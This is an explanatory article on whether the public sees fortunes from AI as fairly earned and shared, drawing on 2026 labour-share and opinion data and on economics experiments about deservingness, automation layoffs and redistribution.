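# Perceived fairness of AI wealth and political stability during rapid automation

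## How a society can grow richer and still reject its new wealth

The perceived fairness of AI wealth is the extent to which people regard fortunes made from artificial intelligence (AI) as rightly earned and rightly shared. AI could greatly raise a country's total income while most of the increase goes to those who own the chips, the data centres and the companies that build the models. People might accept this, vote against it, riot, or support a government that takes the wealth back. The central question is how much their choice depends on whether they think the wealth was fairly earned and shared, and how much on their own wages, bills and jobs.

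A small calculation separates the two. Suppose that a country has an income of 100, of which workers receive 53 as wages and owners receive 47 as profits and other returns on property. American business income divides in roughly this way today. Automation then raises total income to 150. If labour's share falls to 40%, wages come to 60 in all, so workers are 13% better off and owners 91%. If labour's share falls to 30%, wages come to 45, and workers have lost 15% in a country that is half as rich again. Nobody needs a theory of fairness to explain anger in the 30% case. In the 40% case workers as a group have gained, and if they reject the new wealth all the same, their own losses are not an obvious reason. (Averages can mislead here, since some workers could lose their jobs while others get large raises.)

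A transformative transition is a period in which growth and automation move fast enough to shift much of a country's income from wages to owners within years. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that labour's share of American business income fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026. That is a much slower shift, of about two percentage points a decade. A fall from 53% to 40% in ten years would be nearly seven times as fast, and would leave much less time for retirements, retraining and new tax laws to absorb it.

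Most households would not make up as shareholders what they lost as workers, either. The top 20% of American earners hold 87% of directly owned shares and mutual funds, according to Morgan Stanley figures cited in Lichtenberg (2026), *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash*. Their share wealth is about six times their yearly pay, compared with about one year's pay for the bottom 40%.

### Terms

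Perceived legitimacy is the belief that a fortune, or the rule that assigns it, is rightful and that even people who do not profit from it should respect it. This is a matter of opinion, so nearly everyone might accept a fortune that a philosopher judges unjust, or reject one that the philosopher judges just.

Distributive fairness concerns who gets how much. Procedural fairness concerns how that is decided, whatever the result. Residents may think a town council acted fairly when it approved a data centre after open hearings and a vote, and still think the electricity bills they end up with are unfair. Deservingness is the narrower judgement that a particular person has earned an income or has a moral claim to it.

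Economists define rent as income above what it takes to keep an asset or a person in its present use. An oil field that costs $20 a barrel to run and sells its oil at $80 yields $60 of rent per barrel, because the owner would keep pumping at any price above $20. AI profits are harder to classify. No company would build a data centre without hope of a return, so before construction, part of the profit is the return needed to get it built. Once the data centre exists, the owner will run it for anything above running costs, so most of the profit looks like rent. A windfall is a large gain that people see as owing little to the recipient's own effort. People don't always see rent as a windfall, since a star surgeon may collect a lot of rent that her patients think she has fully earned.

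A society can reject new wealth through backlash, unrest or expropriation. Backlash is organised political resistance by lawful means, such as votes, moratoriums and restrictive laws. In the American elections of November 2026, for example, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against development, according to a J.P. Morgan count in Cameron (2026), *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*. Unrest is collective action outside normal politics, from disruptive protest to sabotage and violence. Expropriation is the state taking private assets without full compensation, though it is disputed whether a very heavy tax counts. These outcomes can occur separately. For example, a legislature can expropriate assets when there is no unrest.

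A stable society can also be unjust. Slave societies in the Americas, for example, lasted for generations. The 1960 sit-ins at segregated lunch counters in the American South count as unrest under the definition above, and they helped bring about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. An arrangement for sharing AI wealth could be stable because people think it fair or because they cannot change it, and someone who cares only about order might accept either.

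### From judgement to action

Several steps separate a new fortune from a political upheaval, and the process can stop at any of them. For example, an insurance company might replace 2,000 claims staff with AI agents and then report record profits.

Staff and onlookers first judge where the profit came from (a clever invention, years of investment, or the staff's own past work used as training data) and how management made the decision. The former staff then compare their position with that of shareholders or colleagues who kept their jobs, or with the career they had expected. Resentment at having less than one feels entitled to by such a comparison is called relative deprivation, and people can feel it even when their incomes are rising.

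Resentment becomes political only when people blame someone. The staff may blame the company, the AI developer, the government that let it happen, foreign competitors, or nobody if they see automation as beyond anyone's control. Those who blame somebody must also be able to act, through votes, unions, courts or the power to disrupt. Automation may reduce that ability, since a strike does an employer little harm when machines can do the strikers' work. When people do act, owners and the state may make concessions, repress the protest or wait, and people then judge that response too.

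Concessions run into a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once power or circumstances change. Owners may offer generous payments while they need workers' consent and stop paying when they no longer do. A government may promise to leave profits alone, then tax them heavily once the data centres are built.

This chain is a way of ordering the evidence, not an established law, and real events will not always follow its order. But it helps explain why resentment is so much more common than revolt. If people judged half of all fortunes unfair, felt worse off by comparison in half of those cases, found someone to blame in half of those, and were able to act in half of those, one fortune in sixteen would meet with resistance.

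### The rival explanation

Another long-standing view in the study of protest is that people rebel when they are hungry, out of work or unable to pay the rent, and when they have an opening, such as a weak or divided state, a strong organisation or powerful allies. On this view, complaints about unfairness are always common, so they cannot explain why unrest breaks out in one year and not another. Talk of fairness follows from these conditions, because people who lose their jobs have every reason to call the loss unjust, and organisers will use whatever moral language brings in recruits.

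The objection is serious because hardship and perceived unfairness usually occur together. A survey in which angry people say they were treated unfairly does little to show which one caused the anger. Situations where one occurs without the other provide better evidence. If material loss causes the anger, it should fade once people receive enough compensation, and the same loss should provoke the same reaction however it came about. If perceived unfairness causes the anger, some people should turn down money that comes with an arrangement they think is wrong, and hostility should sometimes rise among people who are gaining. Both could play a part. For instance, hardship might determine when people act, while ideas of fairness determine whom they act against and what they demand.

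### The position in late 2026

The United States at the end of 2026 is an early and imperfect test, because the investment has arrived well ahead of the job losses. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX were set to invest up to $828 billion in data centres, chips and other capital during the year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Yet unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). The low rate makes the labour market look somewhat stronger than it was. Payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month, and *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the labour force had lost a million people in a year.

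Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month in a country with 6.9 million unemployed. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. A tally by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas peaked at 38,579 AI-related cuts in May 2026 and had dropped to 1,265 by October. Layoffs may rise again, since Goldman expects that AI could displace one worker in eleven and finds that firms have tended to wait for recessions to make automation layoffs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*).

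Labour's share of US income was 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since government records began in 1947, while profit margins reached a record high. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the economist Gregory Daco attributes the divergence largely to productivity gains that came before the AI boom, so it would be a mistake to attribute it to AI. By the definition given earlier, the transformative transition has not begun.

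American opinion of AI has soured, though not steadily. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but close to the 40% recorded in 2023. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs over ten years rose from 73% to 79%, and trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%. The Pew surveys compared in Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) show a worse trend over a longer period. In 2021, about two Americans were more concerned than excited about AI for every one who was more excited than concerned. By June 2026, the ratio was above five to one.

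The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to affect the country badly went from 42% to 39%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A change in who answered the survey cannot explain the rise in opposition. The full tables in the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) show a rise of 12.5 points among the 1,241 people interviewed both times.

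Hostility has grown while measured job losses remain small, so unemployment alone cannot explain it. This is the best reason to take perceptions seriously, but it falls well short of showing that fairness is the perception that matters. Defenders of the rival explanation can point out that hourly pay rose by 3.0% in the year to November while inflation was near 4%, so the average worker got poorer. Research by the investment firm Apollo, described by Lichtenberg, found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 percentage points lower in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed, with no significant loss of employment. People also react to losses they expect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 41% of employed Americans worried in the spring about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Adults under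 30, the most hostile group in both the Gallup and the Annenberg surveys, are also the ones looking for entry-level work as AI-exposed firms hire fewer juniors.

Other findings are harder to explain by personal loss. In October, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society but only 49% called it bad for them personally, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). At least 8% must therefore think that it harms society without thinking that it harms them, and the true figure could be much larger. Similar majorities at every income level saw a high risk that AI would increase inequality, although self-interest alone might make the poor worry more. But more respondents saw a high risk of hacking (73%) or of widespread job losses (65%) than of greater inequality (54%), so a good part of the hostility has little to do with who gets the money.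 People can also expect inequality to rise without thinking the resulting fortunes are undeserved, and none of these questions measures whether they think so.

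## Which incomes people regard as deserved

Economists study what people think is fair with spectator experiments, in which uninvolved people divide real money between two others. This avoids some of the problems with asking people directly whether AI fortunes are deserved. Someone who answers no may envy the owners, hope for a share of the money or think the owners dishonest. Spectators gain nothing from how they divide the money, so their choices are better evidence of what they think is fair.

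Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020), in *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*, ran a large experiment in the United States and Norway. They hired 1,334 people online to do small assignments, matched them in pairs, and provisionally assigned $6 to one worker in each pair and nothing to the other. They then recruited 1,000 spectators in each country, gave each spectator a real pair, and asked whether to move any of the money. The workers received whatever the spectator decided and never learned who had started with the $6, so a spectator who moved money was not taking away money that a worker expected to keep.

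The researchers randomly assigned each spectator to one of three groups. The first group was told that a lottery had decided which worker won the $6, and the second that the more productive worker had won it. The third group was told that a lottery had decided the winner, but that each dollar given to the loser would cost the winner two.

| | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Split equally after a lottery | 53.5% | 78.4% |
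| Split equally after a lottery, when sharing wasted money | 58.1% | 76.0% |
| Split equally when the more productive worker had won | 15.3% | 35.6% |

In both countries, spectators cared a great deal about where the money came from and very little about waste.

### Three views of a fair division

Almås and colleagues explain these choices with three views of fairness. Egalitarians think the two workers should receive equal amounts, whatever caused the difference in their earnings. Meritocrats accept a difference caused by productivity but not one caused by luck. Libertarians would leave the earnings unchanged, even if a lottery decided them.

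Each spectator made only one choice, so the researchers estimated how common each view is by comparing groups. They based the egalitarian share on those who split the money equally even when the better worker had won, and the libertarian share on those who let a lottery winner keep everything. For meritocrats, they subtracted the share who favoured the lucky worker from the share who favoured the productive one. By this method, 37.5% of Americans are meritocrats, 29.4% libertarians and 15.3% egalitarians, compared with 42.5%, 13.8% and 35.6% of Norwegians. The remaining 18% of Americans and 8% of Norwegians fit none of the three.

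On these numbers, about three in ten Americans would accept an AI fortune that came from pure luck, and about one in seven would object to it however hard the founder had worked. For the largest group, the answer would depend on how the founder made the money. Two meritocrats with identical principles could therefore disagree about the same billionaire because they believe different things about the company's history.

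Nationality mattered more than party. On a scale from 0 (an equal split) to 1 (everything to one worker), American conservatives left an average inequality of 0.51, and other Americans left 0.40. Norwegian conservatives left 0.32, less than non-conservative Americans, and other Norwegians left 0.19. People in one rich democracy could therefore accept a distribution of AI wealth that would be widely resented in another.

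### Workers and investors

Both people in those pairs had worked. AI income goes largely to people who invested money, so it matters whether the public thinks investing earns a reward the way working does. This is hard to judge from real life because investors tend to be richer than workers, may have inherited what they invest, and take different risks.

Schneider, Valero and Weber (2026), in *On the relative deservingness of capital and labor*, designed an experiment that removes these differences. They paid 1,606 participants $1.20 each to do the same dull job for six minutes, moving on-screen sliders to the midpoint. They then randomly assigned each participant to be a worker or an investor, and paired each worker with an investor. Workers could contribute up to three units of labour to a joint project, and investors up to three units of capital. A unit of labour was two more minutes on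 the sliders, and a unit of capital was 40 cents of the investor's $1.20, which had also taken two minutes on the sliders to earn.

The project's income followed the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Here Y is income, K is units of capital, L is units of labour and A is a scaling constant ($2.50 in this experiment). The exponent α, between 0 and 1, measures how productive capital is relative to labour. In a competitive market, capital would receive a share α of income and labour would receive 1 − α. The researchers drew α at random from 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and 803 American spectators divided the income for all 27 combinations of K, L and α.

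Write s(L, K, α) for the share that a spectator gives to the worker. The spectator's view satisfies *equal deservingness* if, for all amounts X and Z and every α,

s(X, Z, α) = 1 − s(Z, X, 1 − α).

The left side is the worker's share for contributing X units alongside an investor's Z. The right side is the investor's share for contributing X units alongside a worker's Z, with the productivities also swapped. If the two are equal, the spectator doesn't care which person worked and which invested. An egalitarian view satisfies this condition, as do a meritocratic view that pays each side according to the units it supplied and a market libertarian view that pays labour 1 − α. Anyone who satisfies it gives workers exactly 50% on average across the 27 choices.

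The Americans gave workers 52% and investors 48%. In a simpler Swiss version with α fixed at 0.5, 1,109 spectators gave workers 55.6% and investors 44.4%. Spectators favoured workers by about the same amount whatever the inputs, as though they divided the money by other principles and then added a small fixed bonus for having worked.

However, a large minority, 36% of Americans and about 30% of the Swiss, gave more to the investor on average, though many did so only slightly. About a quarter of all the American spectators gave workers between 46.7% and 50%, and 18% of the Swiss were within a tenth of a point of an equal split.

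For a worked example, suppose that the worker contributes three units, the investor contributes one, and α is 0.75, so that capital is the more productive input. Income is 2.5 × 1^0.75 × 3^0.25, or about $3.29. An egalitarian gives the worker half of this, $1.65. A meritocrat gives three quarters, $2.47, because the worker supplied three of the four units. A market libertarian gives one quarter, $0.82. When Schneider and colleagues fitted the average American's choices as a mixture of these views, the egalitarian view had a weight of 0.429, the meritocratic view 0.549 and the market view 0.022, with 0.020 added for labour. The worker's predicted share is then

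0.429 × 0.50 + 0.549 × 0.75 + 0.022 × 0.25 + 0.020 ≈ 0.652,

or $2.14. If the two trade places, so that the investor contributes three units and labour is the more productive input, the investor's predicted share is 61.2%, or $2.01. The difference of 13 cents is the 4-point gap.

For AI, the tiny weight on the market view may matter more than the bonus for labour. In this formula, automation amounts to a rise in α. A rise from 0.25 to 0.75 would increase capital's share in a competitive market by 50 percentage points, but the average spectator gave the investor only about one point more. If people judge the real economy in the same way, they will regard most of a shift from wages to profits as unearned, even if owners receive no more than their machines add to output. The analogy is imperfect because α was drawn at random in the experiment, whereas a company that designs a better chip has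 made its own capital more productive, and spectators might well give it credit for that.

### When a view of fairness meets a ballot

The Swiss experiment took place shortly before the national referendum of 26 September 2021 on taxing capital income more heavily than wages. The proposal would have taxed capital income above a threshold at 1.5 times the rate on wages. Its backers suggested a threshold of about 100,000 francs. The revenue would have paid for tax cuts for people on low and middle wages.

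Spectators who gave more to workers also donated more to the committee campaigning for the tax, and in a later survey they were more likely to report voting for it. The proposal failed, with 35.1% in favour. Of the spectators who favoured the worker in the experiment and reported a vote, 55.1% said they had voted no.

A follow-up survey in 2023 helps explain why. Support for the tax was higher among people who expected it to do less damage to their own finances, to investment and to employment, and lower among people who thought investors were honest and generous. The experimental measure of deservingness ranked 13th out of 33 possible predictors of support for the initiative. Schneider and colleagues reasonably consider this impressive for a measure based on dividing small sums between strangers. But the result also supports the rival explanation, since people who thought labour more deserving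 often based their vote on how they expected the tax to affect the economy.

This seems to conflict with the behavior of the American and Norwegian spectators, who hardly cared when redistribution wasted money. Perhaps they cared less because a stranger bore the loss, while Swiss voters could imagine losing their own jobs. If so, owners of AI companies who want to avoid special taxes may do better by warning about lost investment than by arguing that they deserve their profits.

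Disliking capital income is also different from disliking the rich. In the American study, spectators who favoured labour were more likely to want higher taxes on capital income, but not significantly more likely to want higher taxes on millionaires. A founder who seems to have worked for a fortune might therefore face less suspicion than a passive investor.

### Founders who were early to AI

Founders usually combine hard work with good luck, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed to their success. In *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bill Gates, who was famous for working through weekends and had attended one of the few high schools with unlimited access to a programming terminal.

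They tested how people judge winnings that depend on both performance and luck. 2,400 workers encoded words for five minutes and competed in pairs for $5, and 1,170 American spectators could then move money from winner to loser. In the "lucky outcomes" version, a coin flip sometimes decided the winner instead of performance, and spectators knew how likely this was. In the "lucky opportunities" version, each worker's score was multiplied by a random number between 1 and 4, and the higher result won. A worker who encoded ten words with a multiplier of 3 would beat one who encoded twenty with a multiplier of 1.2, by 30 to 24. In both versions the researchers could calculate the chance that the better performer had lost, so they could compare the two kinds of luck when that chance was the same.

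Spectators redistributed 27.6% of the money when luck came from a coin flip and 23.4% when it came from a multiplier. The gap was widest when the better performer had a 25% to 30% chance of having lost. In those cases, spectators redistributed 34.5% after coin flips and 22.8% after unequal multipliers.

The main reason appears to be that spectators misjudged the effect of small advantages. Many contests are close, so a small advantage often changes who wins. Spectators looked at the difference between the two multipliers. They treated 2 against 1 like 3 against 2, although the chance that the better performer had lost was 46% in the first case and 38% in the second. When Preuss and colleagues told spectators the actual chance, most of the gap disappeared.

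An early start in AI resembles a multiplier. A researcher who already had the right training, rich backers and access to scarce chips when the technology began to work would have gained more from each hour of effort than an equally able latecomer. If people judge founders as these spectators judged winners, they will underestimate that advantage and think an early founder's fortune more deserved than an equally lucky windfall from oil or a lottery. This is an inference, since the experiment involved no founders. The experiment also suggests that founders' favourable treatment might not last. Spectators took almost a quarter of the winner's money even under lucky opportunities, and they became more sensitive to luck when someone did the arithmetic for them. Journalists or politicians who explained how narrowly one AI company beat another could have a similar effect.

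Many people who end up holding AI wealth will have neither founded nor worked for an AI company. Freyer and Guenther (2025), in *Passive inequality and the dilemma of meritocracy*, asked 543 American spectators to divide $10 between two people who had either worked themselves or benefited from the work of a real-life friend. Spectators removed about 80% of the inequality when it came from luck, 5% when it came from people's own effort and 8% when it came from a friend's. Most spectators therefore accepted that people could keep a gain their friend had earned for them.

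This may help the heirs of a founder whom people admire. A bad reputation could pass to heirs in the same way, which matters for the fortunes made in post-communist privatisation. But Freyer and Guenther warn that their experiment was not designed to study inheritance, which involves much larger sums and a deliberate choice to give. They also suspect that the friendship mattered, because earlier experiments with strangers gave different results. Shareholders are usually strangers to a company's engineers, so they are probably more like the investors in the capital and labour experiment than like these friends.

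### Work done with AI

In 11 experiments with 3,846 participants, Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025, *The AI Penalization Effect*) found that people think a worker deserves less for a job done with AI. In the first experiment, people imagined hiring a graphic designer for about an hour's work. They offered $47 on average, but only $33 if the designer had asked to use AI. In another experiment, help from a person did not lower the offer as help from AI did. The average was $49 for a designer working alone, $54 for one working with a second designer and $35 for one working with AI.

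The penalty also appeared with real money. The researchers showed 140 participants four social media posts by gig workers and labelled two of the workers at random as AI users. Participants divided $1 among the four, giving the supposed AI users 35 cents between them and the other two 65 cents. Because the labels were random, the quality of the posts cannot explain the difference. Other experiments in the series suggest that people cut pay because they think AI users deserve less credit, and that this belief affects pay less when a contract fixes the amount.

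In Kim and colleagues' most relevant experiment on the division between wages and profits, participants imagined owning a small business whose five employees had become slightly more productive. About 79% would raise pay, but only 52% would do so if the improvement came mainly from AI tools that the owner had provided. Beliefs about who deserves income can therefore help owners as well as hurt them, because people who credit the machine with a rise in output may see less reason to share the gain with staff. But they may also regard the gain as a windfall that nobody, including the owner, has earned.

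Some people disapprove of AI users strongly enough to pay to reduce their earnings. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) gave 491 people in Britain 40 pence each, which they could keep or use to destroy part of a stranger's £1 bonus. The stranger had earned the bonus by counting small pictures in a grid. Nobody received the money that was destroyed. Participants destroyed about 10% of the bonus when the stranger had no access to a language model, and 36% when the stranger had used one for all five tasks. At least half of the participants destroyed no more than 20% of a full user's bonus, and most of the additional destruction came from a harsher group.

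*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports that workers whom others had judged on their AI use were no more lenient themselves, and still marked down colleagues who relied on it. But these workers were paid for predicting how many correct answers their colleagues would give in a later job, so a low mark may reflect a forecast about skill and be weak evidence of what they thought their colleagues deserved.

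The experiments on resentment toward people who let AI do a small task do not establish that people would resent the owner of the AI far more. The AI users in them had pressed a button or used an existing tool, whereas a founder can claim years of effort in building the AI. Observers might accept that claim, or they might give part of the credit to the millions of people whose writing trained the model.

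### Unfairness or inequality

In *Why people prefer unequal societies* (2017), the psychologists Christina Starmans, Mark Sheskin and Paul Bloom argued that people object to unfairness rather than to inequality itself. They thought laboratory studies had confused the two because, in many of them, no participant had done anything to deserve more than the others, so the only fair split was an equal one.

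The American evidence mostly supports the claim that people object to unfairness rather than to inequality itself. The share of American spectators who split $6 equally fell from 53.5% to 15.3% when the winner had been more productive. The Norwegian evidence fits this claim less well, since 35.6% of spectators there still split the money equally. These Norwegians may think equality is fair, in which case they could also be said to object to unfairness. But if every objection to inequality counts as an objection to unfairness, the claim becomes true by definition and no experiment could test it.

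The more productive worker won all $6 and the other got nothing, but spectators did not know how much more productive the winner had been. Some of those who split the money equally may have been willing to accept a smaller gap. In Freyer and Guenther's experiment, pay was proportional to the number of tasks each person completed, and only 3% of American spectators behaved as egalitarians. The two studies classify people differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that some apparent egalitarians object to rewards out of proportion to the work, not to all inequality.

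It is also risky to extend these results about proportion to AI, because the largest real sum that any of these spectators divided was $10, and AI fortunes might reach $1 trillion. A founder with $100 billion has 10,000 times as much as an early engineer who made $10 million at the same company. A meritocrat who thinks pay should follow hours or effort could not justify that ratio, but one who thinks it should follow the value a person creates might be able to. We cannot tell from the experiments which standard people would apply at that scale.

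People may also object to a fortune for reasons unrelated to how its owner made it. A spectator has no need to consider what a winner might do with $6, which is too little to buy a newspaper or finance an election campaign. Voters do need to consider what an AI billionaire might do with a fortune, and they could decide that the money is deserved but still want to limit the power that comes with it.

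## When people think it fair for a firm to replace workers

In the experiments on deservingness, spectators divided new money between people who had no history together. A firm that replaces its staff with AI ends an arrangement both sides are used to, and people judge such changes largely by comparing them with what came before.

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, derived the rules of this comparison from telephone surveys in Toronto and Vancouver. They read people short scenarios about shops, landlords and employers, and asked whether each action was fair. About 90 to 200 people judged each scenario, and nobody heard more than one version of the same scenario.

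The central idea is the reference transaction, meaning the price, wage or rent that people treat as normal, along with the firm's normal profit. Workers and customers feel entitled to the usual terms, and most people think the firm is entitled to its usual profit. People therefore think it unfair for a firm to worsen the terms to increase its profit, but fair to do so to protect its usual profit.

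| Story | Share who thought it unfair |
|---|---|
| A profitable company cuts pay by 5% because unemployed people would work for less | 77% |
| A company that is losing money makes the same cut | 32% |
| A photocopying shop cuts an employee's pay from $9 to $7 an hour after a local factory closes | 83% |
| The employee leaves, and the shop hires a replacement at $7 | 27% |
| A landlord raises the rent after learning that the tenant has taken a job nearby and is unlikely to move | 91% |
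| A landlord raises the rent to cover higher costs, and the tenant has to move out | 25% |

Hardship does not explain why people judged the two landlords differently. The tenant who has to move is on a fixed income and probably suffers more than the one who pays an extra $40 a month, but far fewer people objected to that tenant's rent increase. A landlord who passes on costs only gets back to the usual profit, while one who exploits a tenant's dependence gains exactly what the tenant loses.

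People judge fairness against a reference transaction because it is normal, even if it is not just. Kahneman and colleagues note that people can get used to terms they once thought unfair. English machine breakers appealed to a similar standard in 1811 when they defended customary wages and prices.

### A profitable firm that automates

Suppose a firm pays ten bookkeepers $50,000 each and could replace them with software costing $200,000 a year. Together, the bookkeepers would lose $500,000 a year until they found other work, and the firm would gain $300,000 a year. Most people would probably tolerate the replacement if the firm was about to fall $300,000 short of its usual profit, because the savings would only make up the shortfall. They would probably object if the firm was already making its usual profit.

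The closest case in the surveys is Mr. Green, a gardener who pays two workers $7 an hour and learns that others would do the job equally well for $6. When his business was doing poorly, 67% of respondents said it was fair to replace the workers or bargain down their pay, compared with 25% when it was doing well. Companies that automate while earning record profit margins will find it hard to argue that they had to.

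In other cases, respondents sided with the firm. When the cost of making a $200 table fell by $20, 53% thought the factory could fairly keep its price unchanged. An earlier study by Kahneman and colleagues found that people judged savings from cheaper materials and savings from greater efficiency with no reliable difference. People therefore allow a firm to profit from greater efficiency if nobody ends up with worse terms than usual. Automation increases efficiency but also leaves somebody worse off, so opinion may depend on whether people are thinking about the efficiency gain or the workers.

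In the photocopying shop example, most people thought the employee was entitled to keep his $9 wage, but they accepted the owner paying a newcomer less. Similarly, a firm that waits for staff to leave and then gives their work to AI should provoke less anger than one that lays off the same number. The people who lose most from this approach are young applicants who never get hired, and they have no existing wage at the firm to defend.

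People may also object less to a firm replacing workers when its competitors have already done so. Respondents were less critical of price rises when competitors had raised prices first. A firm whose rivals have already automated can argue that its usual profit is at risk. Once most firms have automated, people may come to see a small staff as normal.

### Lower prices against lost jobs

In *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024) tested how people weigh the gains from automation against the losses. They surveyed 8,033 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States in March 2022 about a manufacturer introducing new computer technology to raise productivity.

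A sixth of the respondents read only about the harm to workers. An employee of 20 years called the change devastating and predicted that up to 150 people would lose their jobs and the rest would have to accept lower wages. Another sixth read a vague description of harms and benefits, in which production costs would fall, prices might fall too, and some jobs would disappear while others appeared. The remaining two thirds saw specific figures for prices, jobs and wages. Everyone rated how far they agreed that the company's decision was fair, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.23 among those who read only about the harm, 3.68 among those who read the vague description, and 3.37 among those who saw specific figures.

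The people who saw figures took part in a conjoint experiment, a method for finding which features of a complicated choice matter most. Each person rated four tables describing the firm before and after the change. For each table, a computer randomly chose the product, its price, and the number and pay of high-skilled and low-skilled workers. The price could stay the same or fall by 20% or 50%. Because the computer chose each feature separately, tables with a large price cut had the same job losses on average as tables with no price cut, so any difference in their average ratings measures the effect of the price cut alone.

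Price affected fairness ratings more than any other feature. The average rating was 3.19 when the price stayed the same and 3.52 when it halved. Ratings also rose when the firm kept more low-skilled workers or hired more high-skilled ones, and fell when it cut pay more deeply. Larger raises for high-skilled workers made no difference, nor did whether the firm made cars, planes, smartphones or vaccines. The rating was 3.60 when the firm halved the price, hired the most workers and laid off the fewest, and 3.09 when it kept the price the same, hired no one and laid off the most.

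These effects are modest. Halving the price raised the rating by a third of a point, less than the 0.45-point difference between the costs-only story and the vague one, though those two stories also differed in tone because only one quoted a distressed employee. The vague description scored at least as well as the best combination of specific figures, probably because people imagined larger benefits than the tables offered. A company might therefore lose some goodwill when it replaces general promises with figures.

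The tables also didn't show what happened to the owners' profits. In the average American or Canadian table, the high-skilled workforce grew from 200 to 267 and its average pay rose from $100,000 to $138,000. The low-skilled workforce fell from 200 to 100 and its average pay fell from $30,000 to $22,500. The firm's total wage bill would rise from $26 million to about $39 million. Income therefore shifted from low-paid to high-paid workers, whereas the main worry about AI is that it will shift from workers to owners. We can't know from this experiment how many people would have changed their minds on learning that the owners had doubled their income.

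None of this changed what people wanted from government. In their online appendix, Magistro and colleagues report that average support in the costs-only group was 4.04 out of 5 for retraining and 3.51 for a tax on companies that replace workers with machines. Reading about benefits changed support for these and six other policies by less than 0.07 points. People can evidently come to see a firm's decision as fairer and still support taxing the firm.

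### Why information and rhetoric had different effects

Jeffrey (2021), in *Automation and the Future of Work*, found that people's support for redistributive policies stayed the same or fell as they felt more vulnerable to automation. Support for several of these policies rose only when the British survey added rhetoric that made the resulting inequality seem unfair. This effect was strongest among more-educated people. IFOW, a British research institute, describes the rhetoric in its summary, *Automation and the future of work*, as an argument that the rich benefit from automation at the expense of workers.

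Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, seems to have found the reverse. In August and September 2022, 2,977 Americans read a news story about a food manufacturer that was restructuring and laying off 20% of its workforce. The control group's version gave no reason for the layoffs, while the other versions attributed them to automation. Respondents then chose between two statements: that firms are justified in replacing people with robots if they get better work at lower cost, or that there should be limits on how many jobs they replace. In the control group, 35.7% chose the first statement. Reading about automation raised this by 4.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points. It had no effect on how unfair people thought the layoffs were to the workers, and no significant overall effect on the policies they supported.

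Both results can be right, because the studies made different comparisons. Everyone in Ladreit's study read about layoffs, whereas Jeffrey's control group read nothing about automation or job loss. Ladreit's experiment therefore tested whether people saw automation as a better or worse reason for layoffs than an unstated one. Readers given no reason might have suspected greed or bad management, and automation may have seemed more respectable.

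Ladreit and Jeffrey also asked different questions, Ladreit whether the firm was justified and Jeffrey whether the inequality was unfair. Someone could easily think both that a manager had good reason to buy robots and that the owners should share the proceeds. The dual-entitlement rule also helps explain why their results differed. A company that is restructuring sounds as if it may be in trouble, and the rule entitles a company in trouble to protect its profit. Jeffrey's rhetoric described rich people gaining from workers' losses, which the rule forbids.

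In Ladreit's study, about 60% of those who read the automation story still preferred limits, and 84% of the control group thought firms should help displaced workers. The study therefore does not show that Americans approve of replacing workers. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, found that scientific information about the likely effects of automation reduced concern in the United States and Germany, though responses varied with people's existing beliefs about the future of work.

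### Opinion since the arrival of generative AI

Magistro's and Ladreit's surveys both took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and described manufacturers. Programmers and office staff had less reason to identify with a factory worker, but today's AI agents can do much of their work. This matters because Ladreit's respondents became more worried about American jobs after reading about automation, but no more worried about their own. Ladreit thinks this is one reason their policy views did not change.

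There is some evidence that a personal threat does change policy preferences. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh found that workers' preferences depend causally on how likely they think they are to lose their job to automation. Only about a quarter of Arntz and colleagues' respondents were concerned about their own prospects, compared with the 41% of employed Americans who were worried in the Annenberg survey of spring 2026. The two surveys asked different questions, so this is weak evidence that worry has risen. But if more people now feel personally at risk, Ladreit's finding of no effect on policy may be out of date.

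The finding about prices has held up better. In November 2023, several of the same researchers surveyed 6,000 Americans and Canadians about generative AI and offshoring. Magistro, Borwein and colleagues report in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization* that respondents were at least as sensitive to changes in prices as to changes in employment in every scenario. They also preferred AI to offshoring. Retraining was again the most popular response to job losses, and Northeastern University reports that supporters of different parties shared this preference.

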